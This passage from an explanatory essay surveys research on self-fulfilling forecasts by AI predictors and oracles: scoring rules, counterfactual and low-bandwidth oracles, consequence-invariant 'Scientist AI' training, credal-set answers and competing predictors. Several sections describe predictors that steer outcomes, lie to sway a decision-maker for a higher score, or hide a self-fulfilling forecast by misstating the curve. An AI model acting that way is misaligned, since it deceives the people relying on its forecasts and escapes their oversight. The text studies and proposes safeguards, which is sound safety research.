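A better scoring rule might restore honesty. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a rule can bring the forecaster's best report as close as one likes to a correct forecast, provided that f is not too steep. Their rule makes the reward grow exponentially with the announced probability. Under a version that guaranteed an error of at most five percentage points on the startup curve, the forecaster would announce about 0.953, giving the founder a 0.934 chance.

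Under this rule, the same small misstatement would be penalized over a billion times as heavily near 0.9 as near 0.1, so the rule would be hard to use for paying people or training machines. Any rule with such a guarantee provably makes the stakes very uneven. The forecaster also still strongly prefers the highest correct forecast, or the lowest if the rule is reversed. The rule makes her almost honest, but whoever decides which way round to write it chooses between success and failure.

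With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small unless the forecaster's influence is also small. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the squared-error score on 948 randomly generated response functions with five outcomes, and the straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.1.

### Settling, selecting and steering

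A critic could accept all this and still object that causing an outcome is different from choosing it. The example of the newspaper that forecasts bank runs can show the difference. Its forecast would be correct whether it printed 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

In the first case, the editor means to print 10 per cent, but a clerk types 90 by mistake. Readers panic, and the chance of a run becomes 90 per cent, so the misprint is a correct forecast. The clerk has determined how likely the run is, but nobody chose it. In the second case, an editor always prints the highest correct figure out of habit, without thinking about the bank. In the third, an owner who has bet against the bank prints 90 per cent because she wants it to fail.

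All three papers print the same number, and it is equally accurate in each. Three terms help distinguish what happened. A forecaster *settles* an outcome if a different announcement would have led to a different outcome, regardless of how she arrived at hers. She *selects* it if she has a fixed way of picking among the correct forecasts. She *steers* towards it if she picks a forecast because of the outcome it will cause.

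Rewording the question can help distinguish selecting from steering. If the paper instead publishes the probability that the bank will avoid a run, the correct forecasts are 10, 40 and 90 per cent. The editor with the habit still prints 90, which now makes a run unlikely. The owner prints 10 because she still wants the run.

A forecaster who maximises the log score counts as steering under this test, although she doesn't care about the startup. She announces about 0.975 when asked for the probability of success and about 0.025 when asked for the probability of failure. Either way, she makes success more likely, because it is the result she can make most predictable, and a more predictable result earns her a higher score. If the founder had responded more strongly to pessimistic forecasts, she would have made failure more likely.

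The five-step argument shows only that the forecaster settles the outcome, which is as true of the clerk as of the owner. To show that a forecaster steers, one would also need to know why she announces one correct forecast rather than another, and the response function doesn't include her reasons. Treutlein and Hudson draw a similar line. They worry most about a system that systematically picks between fixed points to achieve a goal, and less about one that reaches some fixed point without having picked it for a purpose, though they note that nobody would know in advance which one it would reach. The training methods they recommend are meant to produce systems of the second kind.

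A prediction market can also determine an outcome without any single trader choosing it. Treutlein and Hudson model a market whose published forecast is a weighted average of its traders' reports, with each trader scored on her own report. If each trader has little weight, she gains almost nothing by trying to move the outcome, so the market's forecast ends up close to a correct one. If the market were forecasting the startup's chances, its price could settle near 0.1 or near 0.9, and the founder's prospects would depend on which.

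It is harder for a forecaster to say that he only settled the outcome, rather than chose it, if he knows that another forecast would also have been correct. The clerk doesn't know that about 10 per cent. Suppose the editor does, but prints 90 per cent out of habit. He can truthfully say that the forecast was accurate, but not that accuracy required it. Once he knows that his habit makes a run likely, he is making a decision if he keeps it.

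Tossing a coin doesn't remove this difficulty. If the startup's forecaster lets a fair coin decide between announcing 0.1 and 0.9, she still gives the founder an overall chance of 0.5, five times what it would be if she always announced 0.1.

### The audience's share, and silence

A forecast can bring about an outcome only through the people who respond to it. A newspaper's forecast leads to a bank run when depositors respond by withdrawing their money. If they had ignored the forecast, or if the government had insured their deposits, the forecast would not have caused a run. So the forecaster determines the outcome only given how the audience will respond, and the audience helps determine it too.

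The forecaster's part is still important. The newspaper could have prevented the run by printing a different figure that would also have been correct, whereas no single depositor could have stopped it by waiting.

Limited influence helps more. If the influence is weak enough to leave only one correct forecast, an honest forecaster has no choice to make. A forecaster who wants a high score can still mislead, but under squared error her best-scoring report is wrong by at most half the steepest slope of f. If that slope is 0.2, the error is at most ten percentage points.

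People may also stop believing a forecaster who misleads them. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, model this loss of trust. Each person in their model has two rival guides to what the neighbours will do, the published forecast and her own expectation. Let t be her trust in the forecast, F the probability that the forecast gave to what the neighbours actually did, and E the probability that her own expectation gave to it. By Bayes' rule, her new trust is

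tF / (tF + (1 − t)E)

For example, suppose she starts with a trust of 0.5 and has two neighbours. If the forecast gave the action each neighbour took a probability of 0.9 and she gave each 0.6, F is 0.81, E is 0.36 and her trust rises to about 0.69. If the forecast gave the action either neighbour took a probability of 0, F is 0 and she never trusts the forecast again.

Such a rule penalizes false forecasts but not the choice among true ones. When two figures would both prove correct if printed, a newspaper that always printed the one that made a run likely would earn as much trust as a newspaper that always printed the other. Small exaggerations could also go unnoticed for a long time. For example, if 40 founders were each told they had a 0.975 chance of success, the forecast would predict one failure, and about two would occur.

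The first premise leaves out that a forecaster may also refuse to answer. In Heitzig's model, the founder succeeds with probability 0.4 if the forecaster refuses, which is much better than after a forecast of 0.1 and much worse than after one of 0.9. In Armstrong's example, the charity would receive a million pounds if nobody asked for a prediction. Giving no forecast can therefore be better or worse than giving a correct one, and a forecaster who knows the response function has to compare the outcomes.

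Refusing to give a forecast can also influence people. If a forecaster is known for announcing good news and keeping quiet about bad news, a refusal will discourage the founder as much as a low figure would. Some designers instead ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, but even a correct answer to that question may not describe what happens once people read it.

### When no correct forecast is good enough

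In most of the cases so far, at least one correct forecast led to a good outcome, and the difficulty was settling on that forecast. Góis and colleagues describe groups in which every correct forecast leads to a bad outcome.

The model is a game about a shared danger, such as an epidemic or a flood. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara each have 10, and each can pay 2 to help prevent a disaster. If at least two pay, all three are safe. Otherwise, each loses everything with probability 0.9. It makes sense for a person to pay only if exactly one of the others will, because then her payment is the second one needed to keep everyone safe. If neither of the others pays, her 2 is wasted, and if both do, she is safe without paying.

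A forecaster publicly names the people who will pay, and everyone believes her. If she names nobody, nobody pays, and each can expect to keep only 1. If she names Ann and Ben, they both pay and keep 8 each, while Cara keeps 10. Both forecasts are correct, so accuracy alone gives her no reason to prefer the second. Naming Ann and Cara, or Ben and Cara, would also be correct, so even if she is determined to prevent the disaster, she has to choose who won't pay.

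A false forecast can also keep the group safe. If she names only Ann, Ben and Cara each expect one other person to pay, so both pay. Ann expects nobody else to pay, so she doesn't. The two payments are enough, although the forecast was wrong about all three people.

Now suppose that the three live in a row, with Ben in the middle, and that each depends only on the nearest neighbours. Ann is safe only if she and Ben both pay, and Cara only if she and Ben both pay. Ben is safe if any two of the three pay. A correct forecast that included Ben among the payers would also have to include Ann and Cara, since both would then have reason to pay. But with both of them paying, Ben would be safe without paying, so he wouldn't pay. The only correct forecast is that nobody will pay, which leaves each of them with an expected 1.

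The forecaster could save all three by predicting that only Ann and Ben will pay. Ann and Cara pay because they expect Ben to. Ben pays because he expects Ann to pay but not Cara. Everyone keeps 8, and the forecast is wrong only about Cara. Saving all three is a much stronger temptation to mislead than a slightly better score. An honest forecaster could at best stay silent and hope the neighbours would reach an agreement by themselves.

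The deception would probably not work twice. Ben sees that Cara paid after the forecaster said she certainly wouldn't, so under the rule for updating trust he stops believing the forecaster, unless he had trusted her completely. But the forecaster needs little trust for it to work once. Paying costs Ben 2 and gains him 9 on average if it prevents the disaster, so he should pay if he thinks the chance of that is more than 22 per cent. Even if he would otherwise see no chance of it, a forecast he trusted only 25 per cent would be enough.

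Góis and colleagues also show that a forecaster can bring about the worst result without preferring it. They prove that if everyone belongs to one large group, and each new forecast repeats what people did after the last one, the group is likely to end up with nobody paying. Suppose a group of 20 needs ten people to pay, and the forecaster tosses a coin for each person to decide whether her first forecast names them as paying. If she names exactly ten, those ten pay, and her forecasts remain correct from then on. If she names nine, the other eleven pay once and then everyone stops. If she names any other number, nobody pays at all. The chance of naming exactly ten is about 18 per cent, so more than four times out of five she ends up correctly forecasting that nobody will pay.

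## Rules meant to take the choice away from the predictor

Several researchers have proposed rules that would stop a predictor from choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts. Some change the question, some change how the predictor learns or is scored, and one changes the form of the answer. Each rule moves that choice somewhere else, because something still has to determine what people hear.

### Predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer

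Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a "counterfactual oracle", which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. An unread answer can't influence anything, so the oracle has one correct answer even when an ordinary forecast would have several.

The design uses rewards to make the system predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. After it answers, a random process determines whether people will see the answer. Usually they will, and the system shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads it. Occasionally they won't, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an "erasure". An automatic process then waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy, using a proper scoring rule. Because the system can earn a reward only after an erasure, it gains nothing by influencing readers, and its best answer is the average outcome when nobody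 reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had seen a prediction, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody saw, but not for those that people read.

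For the startup, the counterfactual answer is 0.4, the founder's chance of success without a usable answer. If the founder takes this as an ordinary forecast, the chance falls to about 0.31. Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer becomes irrelevant as soon as someone learns it, because it describes a situation that person is no longer in.

The objection is strong if the founder wants to know what will happen now, but weaker if the reader is deciding whether to intervene. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. For example, a warning that a dam will fail if nobody acts is useful to an engineer, even though it may lead to repairs that save the dam.

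The method also depends on what people do when nobody sees the answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try the treatment even after an erasure, or the system never gets a meaningful reward. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes think people would probably do this, since they still want to know the answer. The 2021 design avoids real erasures by having them happen only in the hypothetical world that the system uses for planning.

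Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. People always read these answers, so if a question has both a self-fulfilling yes and a self-fulfilling no, the oracle can still choose between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions the worst ones to ask it, because the oracle would then be "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

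### When counterfactual predictors predict one another

A counterfactual oracle ignores its own influence but not the influence of other oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will read it but people will read the other's.

Suppose two such oracles consider the startup. Each predicts what would happen if its own forecast went unread, in which case the founder would respond to the other's. Their forecasts p and q are therefore both correct when p = f(q) and q = f(p). Because the startup curve rises throughout, p and q must be equal, and their shared value must be 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. All three self-fulfilling forecasts are therefore possible again, even though neither oracle takes its own influence into account.

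The result is stranger for the traffic forecast, where a jam has probability 0.8 if the forecast is below one half and 0.2 otherwise. One oracle can announce 0.8 and the other 0.2. Each forecast would be correct if drivers heard only the other one, so drivers who hear both learn little about how likely a jam is.

Rubi and Johannes consider a stricter version, in which each oracle predicts a world where it doesn't exist. If there are n oracles, each predicts a world with n − 1, and the reasoning passes through n rounds. For the startup, a single oracle predicts 0.4. Each additional oracle has the same effect as another round of re-forecasting, so the predictions approach 0.1. Even a single oracle may have this problem, because in a world without it, people who wanted an answer might build another oracle, and the first would have to predict the second's prediction.

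One remedy is to ask about a world in which nobody can build an oracle. But that world might be very different from ours, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train a system to predict it. They also suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if a much simpler oracle with fixed answers replaced it. This gives a single answer, but the answer depends on the replacement. If the replacement always answers 0.5, the startup forecast is about 0.417, and if it always answers 0.95, the forecast is about 0.933. Whoever chooses the replacement's answers can therefore determine whether the founder gets a good or bad forecast.

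### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent a predictor from acquiring preferences. Their "Scientist AI" learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", which means engineers may not reward or select a version of the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. For example, they could not release several versions and keep the one that proved most accurate, because this might favour a version that had made the world easier to predict.

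The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. A relabelling, σ, exchanges possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. If someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, for instance, one relabelling might swap heads and tails along with everything that follows from them. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the predictor gives to y if x is true. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

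Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every relabelling σ. A predictor that favoured heads for the sake of its consequences would violate this. Ideal Bayesian reasoning satisfies it, because a relabelling changes neither the prior nor the data. A half-trained predictor will usually make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process instead of to each predictor that it produces.

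They illustrate the definition with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor announces the chance of an upward step, and any announcement from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the actual chance, as in the truth-teller's response function. A predictor could therefore steer the number toward 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above, and every forecast would be correct.

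Consequence-invariance excludes the strategy of aiming for 10 if all announcements are equally likely beforehand. Swapping up and down and reversing the number's sign then leaves every prior probability unchanged. The predictor must therefore announce the same chance of an upward step at 5 as of a downward step at −5. Aiming for 10 would require announcing 3/4 for the first and 1/4 for the second. But the definition still allows a predictor to steer the number toward 0, because that strategy treats the two directions alike.

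The startup lacks this symmetry. Swapping success and failure would turn its correct forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which is a different problem. The swap therefore isn't a permitted relabelling and gives no reason to prefer any one of the three forecasts.

### Would training produce a dangerous predictor?

The safety argument concerns predictors that would cause serious harm even behind a "guardrail", a check that withholds an answer if releasing it seems too risky. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) They prove that

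probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short if we assume C exists, so the argument depends on R and C both being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. They expect C to be small because training never uses information about which predictors cause harm.

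The figure for the chatbot is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimated the danger of flattery might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that reason, so R could be far larger than the illustration suggests. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

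With self-fulfilling forecasts, a predictor can announce 0.1 instead of 0.9 for the startup without making any errors, because either forecast would be correct if announced. An argument that coordinated errors are rare therefore doesn't show that this choice is unlikely.

### Who breaks the tie?

Bengio and colleagues deal with this choice outside the predictor. The predictor supplies the response function, which gives one chance of success for each figure the system might announce. Separate software, which they call the scaffold, then looks for a figure that would be correct once announced. If there are several, the scaffold must choose by "explicit, audited criteria", and if there are none, it can announce the figure that comes closest to being correct.

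One criterion they permit for choosing a forecast is the lowest predicted risk of harm. Suppose the designers define harm as the startup's failure. Failure has probability 0.6 if the system gives no answer, 0.9 if it announces 0.1, and 0.1 if it announces 0.9. The scaffold would then choose 0.9. The guardrail would also withhold 0.1 if its limit were an increase of 1 in the log-odds of failure, because announcing 0.1 raises the log-odds by about 1.8.

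Now suppose the designers worry more about the founder's savings. A founder who hears 0.9 invests them all and has a one in ten chance of losing them, while one who hears 0.1 keeps them in the bank. The same rule would now select 0.1. The predictor has no preference in either case, and the designers have in effect chosen the startup's prospects by how they defined harm.

*The Scientist AI*, a less technical account by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from the same research group, suggests a different criterion, which is that one could choose without regard to consequences by picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If this means the figure nearest to one half, the newspaper whose correct forecasts of a bank run are 10, 60 and 90 per cent would print 60. Under a rule that minimised harm, it would print 10. So the proposal specifies where the choice should happen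 and requires that people be able to inspect it, but it doesn't specify which self-fulfilling forecast to announce.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig would avoid the choice by having the oracle announce a set of probabilities, known as a credal set, instead of a single one. He develops the idea in stages, each of which corrects a fault in the one before:

1. The oracle could list every probability that would be correct if announced alone. For the startup, the list would be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. But the founder would then hear the list, and nothing guarantees that the resulting chance of success is on it.
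2. The oracle could instead announce a set C that contains f(C), the chance of success after the founder hears C. This is too easy to satisfy. The set containing only 0.1 qualifies, as does the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle could still choose between them. The whole range from 0 to 1 also qualifies, but it tells the founder nothing.
3. Heitzig therefore considers what would happen if the oracle announced C or any smaller set within it, including the empty set, which he interprets as a refusal to answer. Let F(C) be the set of all the resulting chances, together with any values that they approach as a limit. He requires F(C) = C.
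4. A larger set has more smaller sets within it, so enlarging C can never remove anything from F(C). By Tarski's theorem, a rule with this property has a least fixed point, contained in all the others. The oracle reports that one.

The set containing only 0.9 now fails. If the oracle gave no answer, the chance of success would be 0.4, so 0.4 has to be in the set too. If an announcement has no influence, the construction gives a single probability, as an ordinary forecast would.

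To work out the answer for the startup, Heitzig has to specify how the founder responds to a set. In his example, the founder pays attention only to the lowest and highest values. With m the midpoint between them and w the distance between them, the chance of success is

(1 − 0.6w) f(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

A wide range thus pulls the chance toward the baseline of 0.4.

The calculation starts from the empty set, whose only result is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 alone would lead to 0.308, so the next set contains 0.4 and 0.308. Announcing 0.308 alone would lead to 0.227, and announcing both values would lead to about 0.273, so the set after that has four values. Continuing in this way, Heitzig finds that the least fixed point contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered values up to 0.4. It includes the pessimistic forecast of 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9.

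He also proposes a variant that must contain the baseline and every probability that would be correct if announced alone. The smallest such fixed point in the startup example is the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. His formula also gives the chance of success after the founder hears each answer:

| Rule | Baseline | Answer | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least fixed point | 0.4 | 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered values up to 0.4 | about 0.22 |
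| Variant | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | about 0.41 |
| Least fixed point | 0.85 | values between 0.85 and 0.9 | about 0.88 |

With a baseline of 0.4, the least answer nearly halves the founder's chance of success compared with giving no answer. The last row uses the same curve with a more confident founder, and the least answer then leaves out 0.1 instead of 0.9. The baseline determines the selection because the calculation starts there and never crosses the unstable point at 0.8.

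This may be better than letting the oracle choose, since the baseline is a fact about the founder and not about the oracle's aims. But people can influence the baseline. If an adviser has taught founders to take silence as bad news, the baseline will be low, and so will the "unbiased" answer.

### Comparison with Kripke's minimal fixed point

Heitzig's construction and Kripke's both start from nothing, repeatedly apply a rule that can only add to what is there, and stop at the least fixed point. But Kripke's learner never reaches a verdict on the truth-teller, while Heitzig's calculation gets the value 0.4 from the empty set. Heitzig notes that if the empty answer didn't count, the least fixed point would be the empty set. The oracle would then say nothing, which would be closer to Kripke's result.

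The word "least" also means something different in each case. Kripke's minimal fixed point makes the weakest claim because it settles the fewest sentences, whereas a smaller set of probabilities makes a stronger claim because it excludes more. Heitzig calls the smallest set the least committal, but announcing that the chance is at most 0.4 is a stronger commitment than announcing that it is between 0 and 1.

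A closer counterpart to Kripke's starting point would be the full range from 0 to 1, which excludes nothing. Applying Heitzig's rule repeatedly narrows it to 0.05 to 0.95, then to about 0.075 to 0.933, and so on toward 0.1 to 0.9. That last interval is the largest fixed point for the startup and is also the one his variant gives. It excludes only the values that no announcement within the range could bring about, and leaves the question between 0.1 and 0.9 open.

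Heitzig has revised the paper since June 2026. The June version works with closed sets, which include their own limits, whereas the revision first considers all sets of probabilities. The revision also adds a theorem about answers that form an interval from the baseline to an equilibrium. In the startup example, the least answer is such an interval, 0.1 to 0.4, if the oracle may announce only intervals. Other additions cover how to find the answer in a finite computation and how Bengio and colleagues' scaffold breaks ties.

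In both versions, the oracle has to know how people would react to sets of probabilities that nobody has announced, but anyone can observe only the reaction to the set it reports. Heitzig also leaves open whether the least answer or the wider one is better. He says the central safety question for his proposal is whether the selection rule itself steers the outcome.

### Making predictors compete

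Another approach is to ask for conditional forecasts. Suppose the founder responds to a forecast only by deciding whether to work on the startup full time or part time, and the chance of success is 0.9 with full-time work and 0.1 with part-time work. The founder can ask for the chance of success under each option separately. Each question has only one correct answer, and the founder decides which option to take.

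A predictor rewarded for accuracy may lie to influence the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker has two options, which lead to a good result with probability 0.5 and 0.25. If the predictor reports both honestly, she takes the first, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is ln 0.5, or about −0.693. If it instead reports 0.2 for the first option, she takes the second, and its expected score rises to about −0.562 because the second option's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single predictor advises someone who always takes the option that looks best.

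Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and give each its own score minus the other's. If the second option is easier to predict, choosing it raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains. The decision-maker judges each option by the more favourable of its two forecasts. If one predictor reports 0.2 for the first option and the other honestly reports 0.5, she still takes the first option, and the dishonest predictor's expected net score is about −0.223. A predictor could get her to choose the second option by exaggerating its forecast for that option to 0.9, but its expected net score against an honest predictor would then be about −1.19.

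Hudson also describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No single forecast for them is correct. A forecast of exactly 70 per cent has the best expected score, but it leaves them without the care. If the hospital instead asks two competing predictors for the risk with and without extra care, honest reporting is an equilibrium and the hospital can see that the care would help.

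The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, and it describes what they do in equilibrium. They have a strict incentive to be honest only about the option that the decision-maker takes. In a simple simulated environment, Hudson found that models trained to compete did not learn to manipulate the decision, and that competition could remove manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned.

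This works because a decision-maker can choose among the options, which a bank's depositors can't do as a group. Each depositor can ask what she will get if she waits, but the answer depends on how many others withdraw. If the others are reading the same forecast, this conditional question also has several self-fulfilling answers.

Competition on an ordinary forecast doesn't give anyone an open choice either. Suppose two predictors forecast the startup's chances, the founder hears the average, and each predictor's score is the other's squared error minus its own. If both announce 0.9, one of them can gain by switching to 0.5. The average drops to 0.7 and the chance of success to about 0.674, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.9. If both announce 0.1, neither can gain by switching. The two cases differ because one predictor can pull the average from 0.9 to below 0.8, but can raise it from 0.1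 only to 0.55, which is still below 0.8. The only equilibrium is therefore 0.1, although neither predictor has any interest in the startup's failure.

### Listing the self-fulfilling forecasts

The predictor could instead show someone all the self-fulfilling forecasts and let that person choose. For the startup, it would report that the chance of success would be 0.1 if the founder heard only 0.1, 0.8 if the founder heard only 0.8, and 0.9 if the founder heard only 0.9.

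Heitzig rejected such a list as an answer because it doesn't describe what happens after the founder reads it. On his formula, the chance of success would then be about 0.41. But the list doesn't have to predict the effect of reading it. Its three conditional statements are true, and they are what someone needs to choose an announcement.

The founder would find the list harder to use, because a person who has seen all three figures may not be able to respond to 0.9 as confidently as someone who heard only that figure. The method works better when the person choosing is not the audience. The newspaper's editor could see all three correct forecasts of a bank run and print 10 per cent. The depositors would respond only to the printed figure, but the editor would be deciding on their behalf. If she published the whole list to be open with them, they might respond differently, and she would need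 a new response function.

A list may also be empty, as for the traffic forecast, or contain every probability from 0 to 1, as when the response function is the identity. When it has a few entries, the predictor could still influence the choice by leaving one out. If it omitted 0.9, the founder would choose between 0.1 and 0.8, and no one could detect the omission from the result, because 0.9 would never have been announced.

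Asking for the whole response function makes it harder for the predictor to hide a fixed point. If it gives the chance of success for many possible announcements, as Bengio and colleagues' predictor could, other people can find the fixed points themselves. To conceal 0.9, the predictor would have to misstate part of the curve, and reviewers could check its figures against the results of similar startups whose founders heard high forecasts. An editor who prints 10 per cent would then know that 90 would also have been correct, and depositors could ask her why she chose 10.
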